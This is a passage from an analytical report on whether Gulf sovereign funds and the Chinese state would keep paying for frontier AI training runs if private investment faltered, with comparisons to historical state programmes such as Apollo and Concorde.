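The lower figure is probably more accurate. MGX already held some shares before February, and ServerNews' *MGX из ОАЭ готова вложить сотни миллионов долларов в Anthropic* cites a Bloomberg report that MGX was considering investing only hundreds of millions in that round. The gain is also unrealized. Anthropic's shares fell by about 8.5 percent the next day, which reduced the value of MGX's stake by at least $1.7 billion.

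### What the money is meant to buy

The Gulf states want income that does not depend on oil. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia hopes AI will contribute 12 percent of its GDP by the end of the decade, and that the UAE is aiming for 40 percent by 2031. A government with such a goal might accept a poor return on a local data centre in exchange for the jobs, skills and services it brings. But it can pursue the goal with existing models, so it has no obvious reason to pay for a larger training run in California.

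The UAE also needs American chips and protection. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes the deal behind the UAE's largest AI project, in which the United States gave the country access to Nvidia's chips and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. This is the clearest case of a Gulf state paying for something other than profit. If the UAE puts $10 billion into an American data centre and expects only $9 billion of value back, it is paying $1 billion for the chips and the alliance, and that $1 billion counts towards *S*.

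However, the UAE may not have to give up anything, because the American data centres could be good investments. It also has less need to pay for access to advanced chips. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that the Trump administration has eased its export rules so that G42 and certain other companies can buy them without seeking approval each time. Washington could reverse this, so the UAE still has a reason to please it, but not necessarily by financing a laboratory that investors have abandoned. Some Gulf funds also invest in China, which received 17 percent of Gulf funds' investments in the first half of 2026, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026).

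Researchers disagree about how far politics drives these funds. Roll concludes that they give their rulers more power abroad but are rarely direct instruments of foreign policy. Roll also concedes that there is no "smoking gun" for most investments that people call political. Sceptics argue that political investing would lower returns, which the rulers need to fund the welfare that keeps them in power. That argument is especially strong for an investment in a laboratory losing $45 billion a year.

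MGX appears to invest in the laboratories for profit. It bought its shares in funding rounds alongside private investors, and a spokesperson said that investing over several rounds had helped it keep what it considers an attractive average entry valuation (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). A funder that cared only about who builds AGI would not need to mention the price. MGX's stakes in three competing laboratories are also consistent with seeking profit.

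MGX's use of outside money limits it further. In August 2025 it was considering raising up to $25 billion from outside investors, with Mubadala and G42 remaining its main backers (Business Recorder's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX could raise up to $25bn for AI fund*). It closed its first fund in July 2026 with $49 billion, $4 billion more than its target. Much of this came from pension funds, other sovereign funds and large institutions, and *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) compares MGX to a global asset manager. These investors want a profit, and a manager that knowingly sacrificed their money for Abu Dhabi's aims would struggle to raise a second fund. In October MGX's board discussed selling some holdings to give investors cash early, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026).

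In a crash, MGX could still demand any outside money it had not yet spent, because investors in this kind of fund usually promise a sum and pay it when the manager finds something to buy. But the whole $49 billion equals only about thirteen months of OpenAI's cash burn, and by November MGX had already invested part of it in 14 companies.

### How the funds behaved after earlier losses

None of the five funds has yet suffered large losses on AI. The nearest precedent in technology is SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which started in 2017. The PIF promised it $45 billion and Mubadala $15 billion. About 60 percent of outside investors' money was in preferred units, which paid 7 percent a year and ranked ahead of ordinary shares. If the PIF's $45 billion was split the same way, its preferred units would pay nearly $2 billion a year, even before any start-up had succeeded.

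SoftBank hoped that the PIF and Mubadala would join a second Vision Fund. Neither did after the office-rental company WeWork, one of the first fund's largest investments, had to abandon its stock-market listing in September 2019, and SoftBank financed the second fund almost entirely itself. The PIF and Mubadala kept investing in technology, but increasingly chose the companies themselves. They had lost confidence in SoftBank as a manager but not in the industry, so Gulf money could also move from a troubled laboratory to its rivals.

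When share prices collapsed during the pandemic in early 2020, the PIF bought nearly $8 billion of shares in companies such as Boeing, Disney and Facebook, and sold many of them within months. Diego López, the founder of Global SWF, told Semafor that some Gulf funds might look for bargains again. After an AI crash, this would help a laboratory only if the funds bought new shares from it, rather than existing shares from other investors.

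Saudi Arabia has been far more patient with projects at home. The Line, a planned city for about 9 million people in a single 170-kilometre structure, is part of Neom, a $500 billion development that the crown prince championed. The PIF wrote about $8 billion off its megaprojects in 2024. Yet Okaz's *2.57 تريليون ريال استثمارات «PIF» المحلية.. 76% من إجمالي الأصول* puts the megaprojects' value at 227 billion riyals ($61 billion) at the end of 2025, somewhat more than after the write-down, so the PIF had probably kept adding money. A commercial developer would be very unlikely to start The Line, let alone continue after such a loss.

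Saudi Arabia lost that patience in 2026. The fund's governor, Yasir Al Rumayyan, said finishing The Line by 2030 was "not a must", according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's PIF targets 80 per cent domestic investment* (2026). The government also suspended a cube-shaped skyscraper project in Riyadh and withdrew funding for the LIV Golf tour. The economy minister said Saudi Arabia was moving from spending at any cost to spending at the right cost, according to Soha's *Kinh tế suy giảm, bất ổn leo thang*.

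For now, AI benefits from these cuts. The Japan News' *Saudi Arabia Wealth Fund Set to Announce Strategy Revamp, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Neom will shift from futuristic tourism to industry, renewable energy and data centres, which can use seawater for cooling. The Line and Zuckerberg's metaverse each had a powerful sponsor who supported it through years of disappointment and then found something more attractive, and the same could happen to AI.

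### Stargate UAE and the war

The Gulf's largest AI project is a planned campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, at a cost of about $30 billion. Its partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, starting a war in which Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had still not returned to normal in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed and which Iran has attacked during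 the war.

Emirati officials have been redesigning the project since then, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six sources. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with better protection. The rest will probably be spread across several sites around the country, some underground or inside mountains, with air defences and backup power. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

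Spreading computing across separate sites protects the investment. These sites can answer users' queries well, but they are less suitable for large training runs. Even the original plan had a strong commercial and domestic side. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first gigawatt would be enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

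The war has also put the plans of the main tenant, OpenAI, in doubt. The company had not yet signed a lease for its share of about 20 percent of the campus, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI замразява мегасделка за дата център в Абу Даби*. ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026) describes the leasing plan as suspended. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress in the UAE. On 2 November it signed four other agreements with government bodies and companies in Abu Dhabi, according to Gulf News. Construction of Stargate UAE was continuing that month.

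If OpenAI never signs, Abu Dhabi will have to decide whether to finish the campus without its main customer, which would test whether it acts as a strategic funder. Fakti.bg reports a cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, including servers. At that price, all 5 gigawatts would cost $250 billion, or almost two-thirds of Mubadala's assets.

### Oil income and the PIF's cash

Unlike a founder's fortune, oil revenue does not fall whenever technology shares do, but the war showed that it can fall for other reasons. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the region's oil leaves, and Saudi oil activity in the third quarter of 2026 was 20.4 percent lower than a year earlier. The Saudi government raised its projected deficit from 165 billion riyals ($44 billion) to 245 billion ($65 billion), according to EnterpriseAM's *Moody’s sees Saudi Arabia reprioritizing toward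 projects that generate liquidity sooner* (2026).

The Financial Times counted at least $106 billion of unfinished deals in North America and Europe that depended on Gulf commitments (FT中文网's *How the Iran war put billions of Gulf-backed dealmaking in doubt*). The funds nevertheless increased their dealmaking in the first three months of the Iran war (Hancock 2026, *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf’s*). This is good evidence that they can keep investing through a fall in oil income. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a crash in AI, because the value of their AI holdings was rising at the time.

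A longer war could still reduce how much the funds invest abroad. López expects that governments might then use the KIA and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority to support their budgets, while other funds rescue airlines and finance local arms makers.

The PIF is the most financially stretched. It earned $17 billion in 2025, more than double the previous year, but its return has averaged only 5.8 percent a year since 2017, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Saudi Arabia's $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* puts its debt at nearly $200 billion, or 21 percent of its assets, compared with 10 to 15 percent for a typical large sovereign fund. The government is short of cash and has sharply cut its contributions to the fund. Houthi missiles damaged the PIF's headquarters in Riyadh on 19 November, the same day that Anthropic's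 listing gave MGX a $20 billion paper gain.

About three-quarters of the PIF's assets are in Saudi Arabia, many in companies and building projects that it could not sell quickly. Its treasury portfolio, the part closest to cash, was worth 133 billion riyals ($35 billion) at the end of 2025. Moody's forecasts that the fund will spend 600 billion to 800 billion riyals from 2026 to 2030, or $32 billion to $43 billion a year. Even the higher amount, spent entirely on OpenAI, would not quite cover the company's cash burn.

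The PIF's plans for AI in Saudi Arabia may already be too expensive. The country wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $95 billion, roughly half of the PIF's likely total spending over those five years, so other investors will have to help. The PIF has sold 49 percent of HUMAIN for $2.6 billion, apparently to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, in which it also owns shares. This price values HUMAIN at $5.3 billion, about a tenth of the cost of one gigawatt.

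### How far Gulf money would go

Gulf funds invested $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Semafor, a pace of about $108 billion a year. Even if all of that went into AI, it would pay for less than eight weeks of the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026, though it could keep two laboratories of OpenAI's size running.

Much of the Gulf funds' money currently goes to things other than frontier AI training. The PIF spent more than any other sovereign fund in 2025, but without its purchase of the video-game company Electronic Arts it would have come twelfth. Money they spend on new shares in an AI laboratory is much more likely to reach frontier training. In May 2026 Anthropic said it would use its $65 billion round, to which MGX contributed, to expand its computing capacity.

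Hardly anyone at home can stop a Gulf ruler who decides to pay for a training run. A crown prince can approve in a day funding that the US Congress might debate for a year, and he can reverse the decision just as quickly. Foreigners have more power to stop him. The US government can refuse export licences for chips or block the purchase of an American company on national-security grounds. A laboratory can also turn the money down, as Anthropic did at first for security and moral reasons, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic later relented, and a laboratory close to bankruptcy would find it even harder to refuse.

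If the Gulf states spent 1 percent of their funds' $5 trillion each year, about $50 billion, on one frontier training run a year, they would reach that limit in less than three years, assuming the first run cost $4 billion and the cost then grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. They could keep funding runs for longer by selling more assets. Kuwait could do so most easily because its fund, the Kuwait Investment Authority, is the largest of the five and holds mostly foreign investments, but the fund has put only about 0.3 percent of its money into AI.

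## Chinese state and local-government money

China's leaders can draw on more kinds of public money than the US government or the Gulf monarchies can. They control the largest banks and telephone companies. Ministries, provinces and cities also run investment funds. But private companies pay for most of the country's AI, and they are running short of cash. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed Chinese companies will double their spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). Revenue from their AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of that.

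The STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, lost 43 percent between late July and late November. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two listed AI developers, fell to about a tenth of their earlier highs, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* (2026). If states step in when private investors lose confidence, China is a likely candidate to do so first.

### The channels and their size

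Much of the public money passes through guidance funds, in which the state puts up part of the capital and tries to raise the rest from local governments and private investors. The fund sizes in the table come from Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, and the bank loan figure comes from China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025).

| Channel | Size | What it mainly pays for |
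|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan | Chip-making equipment and materials |
| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan | Young companies, from computing to applications |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan | Start-ups in chips, AI, quantum computing and biotechnology |
| All guidance funds together | 7.7 trillion yuan promised by the end of 2024 | Every industry the state favours |
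| Bank loans to small technology firms | 3.27 trillion yuan outstanding at the end of 2024 | General business borrowing |
| China Mobile's computing budget | 37 billion yuan in 2025 | Data centres for cloud customers |
| Compute vouchers in Shenzhen | Up to 0.5 billion yuan a year | Part of developers' computing bills |
| Electricity discounts in some provinces | Up to half the power bill | Data centres with Chinese chips |

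The rows overlap. For example, the chip fund has invested in the AI fund, and the 7.7 trillion yuan includes national as well as local funds.

A compute voucher pays part of a developer's bill for rented chips. Shenzhen covers up to half the bill for training a model, or 60 percent for a start-up, up to 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) per recipient. A developer would need more than 570 vouchers of that size to pay for the $856 million run in the worked example, so vouchers help small companies adapt models but do little to fund frontier training runs.

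Electricity discounts in provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia partly compensate data centres for using weaker Chinese chips. If these chips need 40 percent more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, a data centre using them at half price would pay 70 percent of what a centre with Nvidia's chips would pay at full price.

A rough estimate of Chinese state funding for AI is 260 billion yuan ($39 billion) a year, less than OpenAI's cash burn. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* puts government venture capital at $912 billion over a decade, or about $91 billion a year. If a quarter of that goes to AI, close to the share Wang gives for guidance funds between 2000 and 2023, it comes to $23 billion, or about 150 billion yuan. The third chip fund adds 69 billion yuan a year if it spends its money over five years, and China Mobile adds 37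 billion. The estimate counts some chip money twice and leaves out bank loans and the other telecom operators, so it could be wrong by a wide margin.

Alibaba and Tencent together spent 120.4 billion yuan on capital goods in the second quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), which estimates that at least 80 percent of it was for AI. They spent another 131.9 billion in the third quarter. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and publishes no accounts, planned to spend 200 billion for the year, according to Global Times' *What are China's tech giants betting on with AI spending?* (2026). At that rate, the three companies would spend about 700 billion yuan a year. Even after deducting the fifth of Alibaba's and Tencent's spending that may not have been for AI, the total is more than twice the estimate for the state.

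The state's contribution would more than double under a plan that Bloomberg reported in June. Officials were drafting a proposal to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, or 400 billion yuan a year, mainly with money from government bonds. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. The plan was at an early stage, and no ministry had confirmed it (Avcioglu, 2026, *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*).

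Seven weeks later, the state planning commission forecast 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, but its spokesperson said the networks depend mainly on investment by companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). It is unclear whether the 4 trillion yuan includes the reported plan. If it does, companies would still have to provide the other half.

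### The state's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, is the clearest case of state money reaching a frontier developer. In June 2026 it took outside money for the first time, raising about 51 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion himself, and the national AI fund supplied about 980 million, according to 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The fund's contribution was 1.6 percent of its capital.

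The second round raised 105.5 billion yuan by the end of October. State investors provided about 27 percent of it, up from 2 percent in June (杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, citing The Information). China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and others each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. State investors contributed about 29.5 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) over both rounds, more than five times the maximum combined value of the Pentagon's four contracts with AI laboratories. The state's contribution would pay for a 100-day training run at the rent Anthropic pays, or fund OpenAI for about five weeks.

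The state share rose while Chinese technology stocks were falling, as the case for strategic funding predicts. But private investors had not left. Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan to each round, and the battery maker CATL and its chairman doubled their contribution from 5 billion to 10 billion. DeepSeek had doubled its target during the round because Nvidia's chips were becoming more expensive and it wanted a reserve in case the AI bubble burst. State companies may have filled the larger round simply because they had the cash.

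The terms are mixed evidence of whether the state would accept a lower return. Investors in the first round gave up their voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Liang had told them that he put research towards AGI ahead of short-term profit. An investor who accepts this is unusually patient, but Tencent, a private company, accepted it too. Only the national AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek and kept its votes, so the state gained some influence for a small sum. DeepSeek is also preparing to list on the stock exchange, which would let investors sell at a profit later. China Mobile and China Telecom could also benefit commercially, because they own data centres that DeepSeek might rent.

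Other laboratories have received less. City investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai put roughly 2.8 billion yuan into Zhipu in 2025. The chip fund, which negotiated to lead DeepSeek's first round, had never publicly backed another language-model developer, according to Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*. Even after the recent increase, the state money that can be traced to frontier laboratories is a small part of what China spends on AI.

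Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem. In November 2026, Stan quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

### Why cities build without customers

Most local money goes into buildings and chips. Cities began writing their own AI policies after the national plan of 2017, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes. More than 30 were developing AI computing centres by late 2025, according to Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*. A city can have good reasons of its own to build one that nobody needs:

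1. Beijing declares AI a priority and encourages cities to build moderately ahead of demand. Local funds change their mandates to show that they are following.
2. Officials move to a new post every three to five years, and their superiors judge them on progress they can measure by then. A data centre adds to local investment as soon as construction starts, whether or not it has customers.
3. The city controls the supply of land, so it can offer a site cheaply.
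4. State-owned companies can press banks for low interest rates. Rhodium Group's *China’s Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) finds that this is especially true of local ones, and that a growing share of bank lending goes to state companies. Cities also issue bonds for particular projects.
5. The loans fall due after the official has left.

Suppose a city builds a 2-billion-yuan centre with 400 million of its own money and borrows the rest at 3 percent, with the principal due after ten years. Interest is 48 million yuan a year. After four years, the city has spent 592 million yuan, and an official who leaves then can claim credit for a 2-billion-yuan project. Later officials must find another 288 million for interest and the full 1.6 billion to repay the loan, by which time the chips may be out of date.

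Companies that take the city's money have similar incentives. Officials often require a company to reinvest locally, so it may open an office or a small data centre there to satisfy them.

Cities have used such methods before. During the 2008 stimulus, local investment companies financed public works, and even counties with little money set them up, according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. The property market has since collapsed, leaving local governments looking for another source of growth. Caixin Global's *For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate* (2026) argues that computing centres cannot fill the gap, partly because they create jobs and demand differently. A housing estate employs builders and fills with families who buy furniture, while a data centre needs a few dozen technicians and most of its cost goes on chips from elsewhere.

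### Idle data centres and scarce chips

After ChatGPT appeared, local governments and companies proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Wang reports that many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. A national plan was meant to move computing work to western provinces with cheap electricity, but many of the new projects were elsewhere.

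Chinese laboratories were short of computing power at the same time. The idle centres were little help to them, because many had small clusters, older chips or inexperienced operators. Some were also too far from potential customers to be used for answering queries.

Beijing responded by telling local governments to build according to local conditions and by tightening approval for new projects. It is also trying to connect the existing centres so that customers anywhere can rent spare capacity. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that the national platform has attracted more than 10,000 business users.

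These restrictions have not stopped the build-out. By June 2026, China's AI computing capacity had reached 2,185 exaFLOP per second, 177 percent more than a year earlier. If that figure refers to calculations with 16-bit numbers, it equals the capacity of about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days, this capacity would perform about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times as much as the $10 billion cluster in the worked example. But it is spread across the country, and the national platform cannot combine it into one training cluster.

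### Losses in older industries

China has accepted heavy losses in other industries and ended up leading some of them. People who expect it to keep paying for AI often cite solar panels, electric cars, display screens and chips.

| Industry | How long losses ran | Who absorbed them | When support ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | About 2011 to 2013, and again from late 2023 | Shareholders, bondholders, banks and workers | Subsidies for new large solar farms ended in 2021, and export tax rebates in 2026 |
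| Electric cars | For many makers, from the mid-2010s until they closed | Investors, suppliers and some cities | National purchase subsidies ended in 2022, and a tax exemption was halved in 2026 |
| Display screens | At BOE, four of the six years from 2005 to 2010 | Cities, banks and shareholders | It moved to newer kinds of screen |
| Memory chips | At CXMT, from 2016 to at least mid-2025 | The city of Hefei, national funds and other shareholders | It continues |

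The solar industry shows how little protection a single company may have, even when the state supports its industry. Suntech, once the world's largest maker of solar panels, defaulted on its foreign bonds in 2013, and its main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt. State banks had lent generously to solar companies, but neither they nor the city of Wuxi saved Suntech's shareholders. The Chinese industry survived and still makes most of the world's solar panels.

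Wang counts about 500 electric-car ventures founded between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 400 closed once subsidies began to shrink and competition intensified. The survivors' cars had become cheap enough to sell abroad, and in 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. Some cities rescued companies they favoured. In 2020, investors led by the city of Hefei put 7 billion yuan into the car maker NIO, which had lost money every year since its founding in 2014.

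Hefei had done something similar in 2008, when it helped finance the display maker BOE's first large factory in the city. That investment eventually made money as foreign rivals left the liquid-crystal screen market. In 2023, state investors in Chengdu agreed to supply almost half the equity for a 63-billion-yuan BOE factory that would make a newer kind of screen.

The chip industry is the best evidence that the Chinese state will keep funding a technology despite losses and failures. CXMT, a memory-chip maker that Hefei helped to found, had accumulated about 41 billion yuan of losses by mid-2025. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, promised a 128-billion-yuan chip factory in 2017. The district government took over the company in 2020, and Hongxin dismissed its staff without having made a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, defaulted on its bonds the same year, and investigators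 later detained the head of the national chip fund. The planning commission warned that anyone who supported a failed project would be held accountable. Yet in 2024 the state launched a third chip fund, larger than the first two combined.

China tolerates losses in industries it considers strategic, but often not at individual companies in those industries. Its national support for chips has continued despite losses, which makes it about as clear an example of strategic funding as one could find.

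This record is harder to apply to frontier training. CXMT lost about $6 billion over nine years, which OpenAI would burn in about seven weeks at the rate it expects for 2026. State support for electric cars was far larger. CSIS estimates it at $231 billion from 2009 to 2023, but that is still only about $15 billion a year, a third of what OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. Patient funding also pays off less for frontier models, because a model may lose most of its value within months and need replacing every year, while a screen factory can keep producing for a decade or more.

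### The campaign against ruinous competition

Chinese AI already resembles the case in which price competition destroys returns while usage grows. By mid-2023, the country had at least 130 large language models. Wang reports that competition between them cut the price of using a model by more than 90 percent. Usage on public clouds was nearly five times as high in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. That is an almost tenfold rise in the rate of use, but at a tenth of the price it would bring in no more revenue.

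Revenue has grown since, but from a low level. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) gives Rhodium's estimates of $4 billion a year for ByteDance's AI, $2.4 billion for Alibaba's and $1.6 billion for Zhipu's. Customers pay $0.04 to $0.50 per task with a Chinese model and $2 to $4 with one of Anthropic's. Many Chinese developers also let customers download and run their models without paying.

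The Chinese word for such self-defeating competition is *neijuan*, or involution. Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price cuts, and the Communist Party's Politburo has launched a campaign against them. Industry associations have signed pledges, and a draft law would ban sales below cost. Solar companies have set up a joint venture to buy and close surplus factories.

Wang judges that the campaign has produced no meaningful results. Many observers doubt that the state will enforce it, because cheap models spread AI through the economy even as they ruin investors. If the state's priority is to spread AI, it has little reason to restore the laboratories' profits, and they will still need outside money for each new training run.

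### Debt

Local governments have less to spend than the size of their funds suggests. Their income from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to under 5 trillion in 2024. In late 2024, Beijing let them replace 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt with official bonds, which lowered their interest payments and postponed repayment. Logan Wright of Rhodium argues that the financial system that drove China's growth for two decades now holds it back. In ChinaTalk's *Logan Wright on Broken China*, he says investment is contracting and the economy probably shrank in mid-2026, a much gloomier view than the official growth figures suggest.

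State funds also dominate the market where a laboratory would look for a replacement investor. Together with state companies, they supplied 78 percent of the capital in Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2023, according to Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*, which describes these state investors as notoriously averse to risk.

Government investors' contracts might make a crash worse. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture deals contain a redemption clause, which obliges a company to buy back an investor's shares with interest if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. If a fund invests 100 million yuan at 8 percent compound interest and the company has not listed after five years, the company owes the fund about 147 million yuan. If a crash stopped new companies from listing,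 many of these debts would fall due together, and investors would be taking cash out of laboratories when the laboratories most needed it. DeepSeek could instead make its investors promise to stay for five years, but few start-ups have that much bargaining power.

The central government can still borrow when cities cannot. Rhodium expects the companies to spend more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. If they halved that, the draft plan's 400 billion yuan a year would fill about two-thirds of the gap. But that money would mostly buy Chinese chips and support services such as health care and transport.

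### Chips that money cannot quickly buy

American export controls prevent Chinese companies from freely buying the chips they have the money for. The New York Times reported an Epoch AI estimate that by June 2026 Chinese companies owned computing power equal to about 2.6 million H100s, compared with 20 million for American companies. Some of the Chinese companies' chips were smuggled. On a Chinese resale site, sellers were asking almost $3 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, about eight times the American price.

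At that price, the whole $15.8 billion of DeepSeek's second round would buy about 5,300 eight-chip servers, or 42,000 chips. At the American price, it would buy almost 340,000 chips. A large laboratory would negotiate better terms than a buyer on a resale site, but the comparison shows how much of any extra funding could go to middlemen.

Renting chips abroad was one way around US export controls until November, when the US government began requiring licences for it. Nvidia said the same month that it would stop exporting chips to China. The alternative is for China to make its own chips, and its three national chip funds have raised 687 billion yuan for that since 2014. Chinese AI chips remain at least two generations behind, according to Meta.mk. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and developing its own takes years even with unlimited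 money.

Beijing's push for Chinese AI chips means that state money, and some private money, buys less frontier training for now, though it gives chip makers guaranteed customers and may pay off in the long run. Data centres that receive any state money must use only Chinese AI chips, according to guidance reported in The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026). ByteDance is also spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips, partly to heed Beijing's call (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*).

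Analysts disagree about whether money or chips matter more. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) treats the export controls as a bottleneck that even massive state support can hardly overcome, and Wang does not think funding is the main constraint. Wright told the New York Times that financing would "be probably more decisive" in the long run. Chinese buyers pay eight times the American price for a B300 server, which suggests that chips are scarcer than money at present. But high prices also use up the money faster. Financing may matter more, as Wright expects, once Chinese factories can make enough good chips and someone has to pay for them all.

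### What Beijing wants

How long the state would pay depends on what it wants from AI. One view is that it wants AI used widely in factories, hospitals and offices. RAND found that Chinese policy debate concentrated on economic and industrial uses, while Americans sometimes spoke of a race to AGI. The official goal for 2030 is a $100 billion AI industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value elsewhere in the economy. A national initiative from 2025 also sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI. Global Times, a state newspaper, praises Chinese companies for finding practical applications while American ones pursue "extreme performance breakthroughs". The newspaper has an interest in presenting a shortage of computing power as a choice, but spending patterns support its account.

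The other view is that Beijing is racing for AGI but says little about it. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, although it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. In a later study covering developments to March 2026, RAND finds that industrial policy under Xi has moved from catching up towards national security, self-reliance and leadership at the frontier. State investors have now put billions into DeepSeek, whose founder openly aims for AGI. In arguing for a limited slowdown, Amodei assumes that projects linked to the Communist Party would overtake American companies if those companies slowed too much.

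Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, answers that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. One example is the 4 trillion yuan for computing networks, which could be mistaken for a bid for AGI. The government lists the networks alongside water pipes and power grids, and expects companies to pay for most of them.

The sums so far support the practical reading. The third chip fund alone is more than eleven times the size of the state's known investment in DeepSeek. If private returns failed, Beijing would probably protect chip makers and data centres first, as it has protected strategic industries before. It could then keep one or two laboratories going for a few billion dollars a year, but matching the largest American runs would take far more money, as well as chips it does not have.

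## State technology races that outlasted commercial logic

People who expect governments to keep paying for AI often cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme. Both succeeded, so looking only at them makes states seem more persistent than they are. The table adds two programmes that the US Congress cancelled and three with mixed histories: the Concorde airliner, Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative against Soviet missiles, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that an international partnership is building in France.

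The GDP shares for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The other shares are estimates from published budgets. A year counts as near the peak if the programme's share of GDP was at least about three quarters of its highest.

| Programme | Motive | Peak yearly cost, share of GDP | Years near the peak | Commercial prospects at the time | What ended or saved it |
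|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Build an atomic bomb before Germany | 0.4% | About 2 | None intended | It succeeded and the war ended |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | Reach the Moon before the Soviet Union | 0.4% | About 5 | None intended | It ended after six landings |
| Concorde, from 1962 | Prestige and a stronger aircraft industry | 0.1% (Britain) | At least 6 | Doubtful from the start | A treaty saved it, then jobs |
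| American supersonic airliner, 1963–71 | Compete with Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 | 0.03% (requested) | At most 4 | Doubtful | Congress cancelled it |
| Superconducting Super Collider, 1987–93 | Regain the American lead in particle physics | 0.01% | 2 | None intended | Congress cancelled it |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–93 | Stop Soviet nuclear missiles | 0.07% | About 7 | None intended | It shrank into a narrower programme that continues |
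| ITER, treaty signed in 2006 | Show that fusion can yield energy | 0.005% (EU) | No sharp peak | Decades away | A treaty among seven members sustains it |

Governments expected only two of the seven projects, the airliners, to make money, so only those two directly test whether a state keeps funding a project that no longer looks profitable. The other five show how long a state will pay for something that never had a market.

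### Apollo's budget fell before the landing

In April 1961, days after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit, President John F. Kennedy asked for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win". NASA had already studied a Moon landing, so it could answer quickly. Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years, to about $42 billion a year in today's money (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*).

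Apollo spending peaked at about $3 billion in 1966, three years before the first landing, and fell to $2 billion in fiscal 1969 and $0.9 billion in fiscal 1971. Berg and Ho assume a national AI project would get 0.8 percent of GDP, but that share covered everything NASA did at the time. Apollo alone took about half of it, so an AI project on Apollo's scale would have about half the money they assume.

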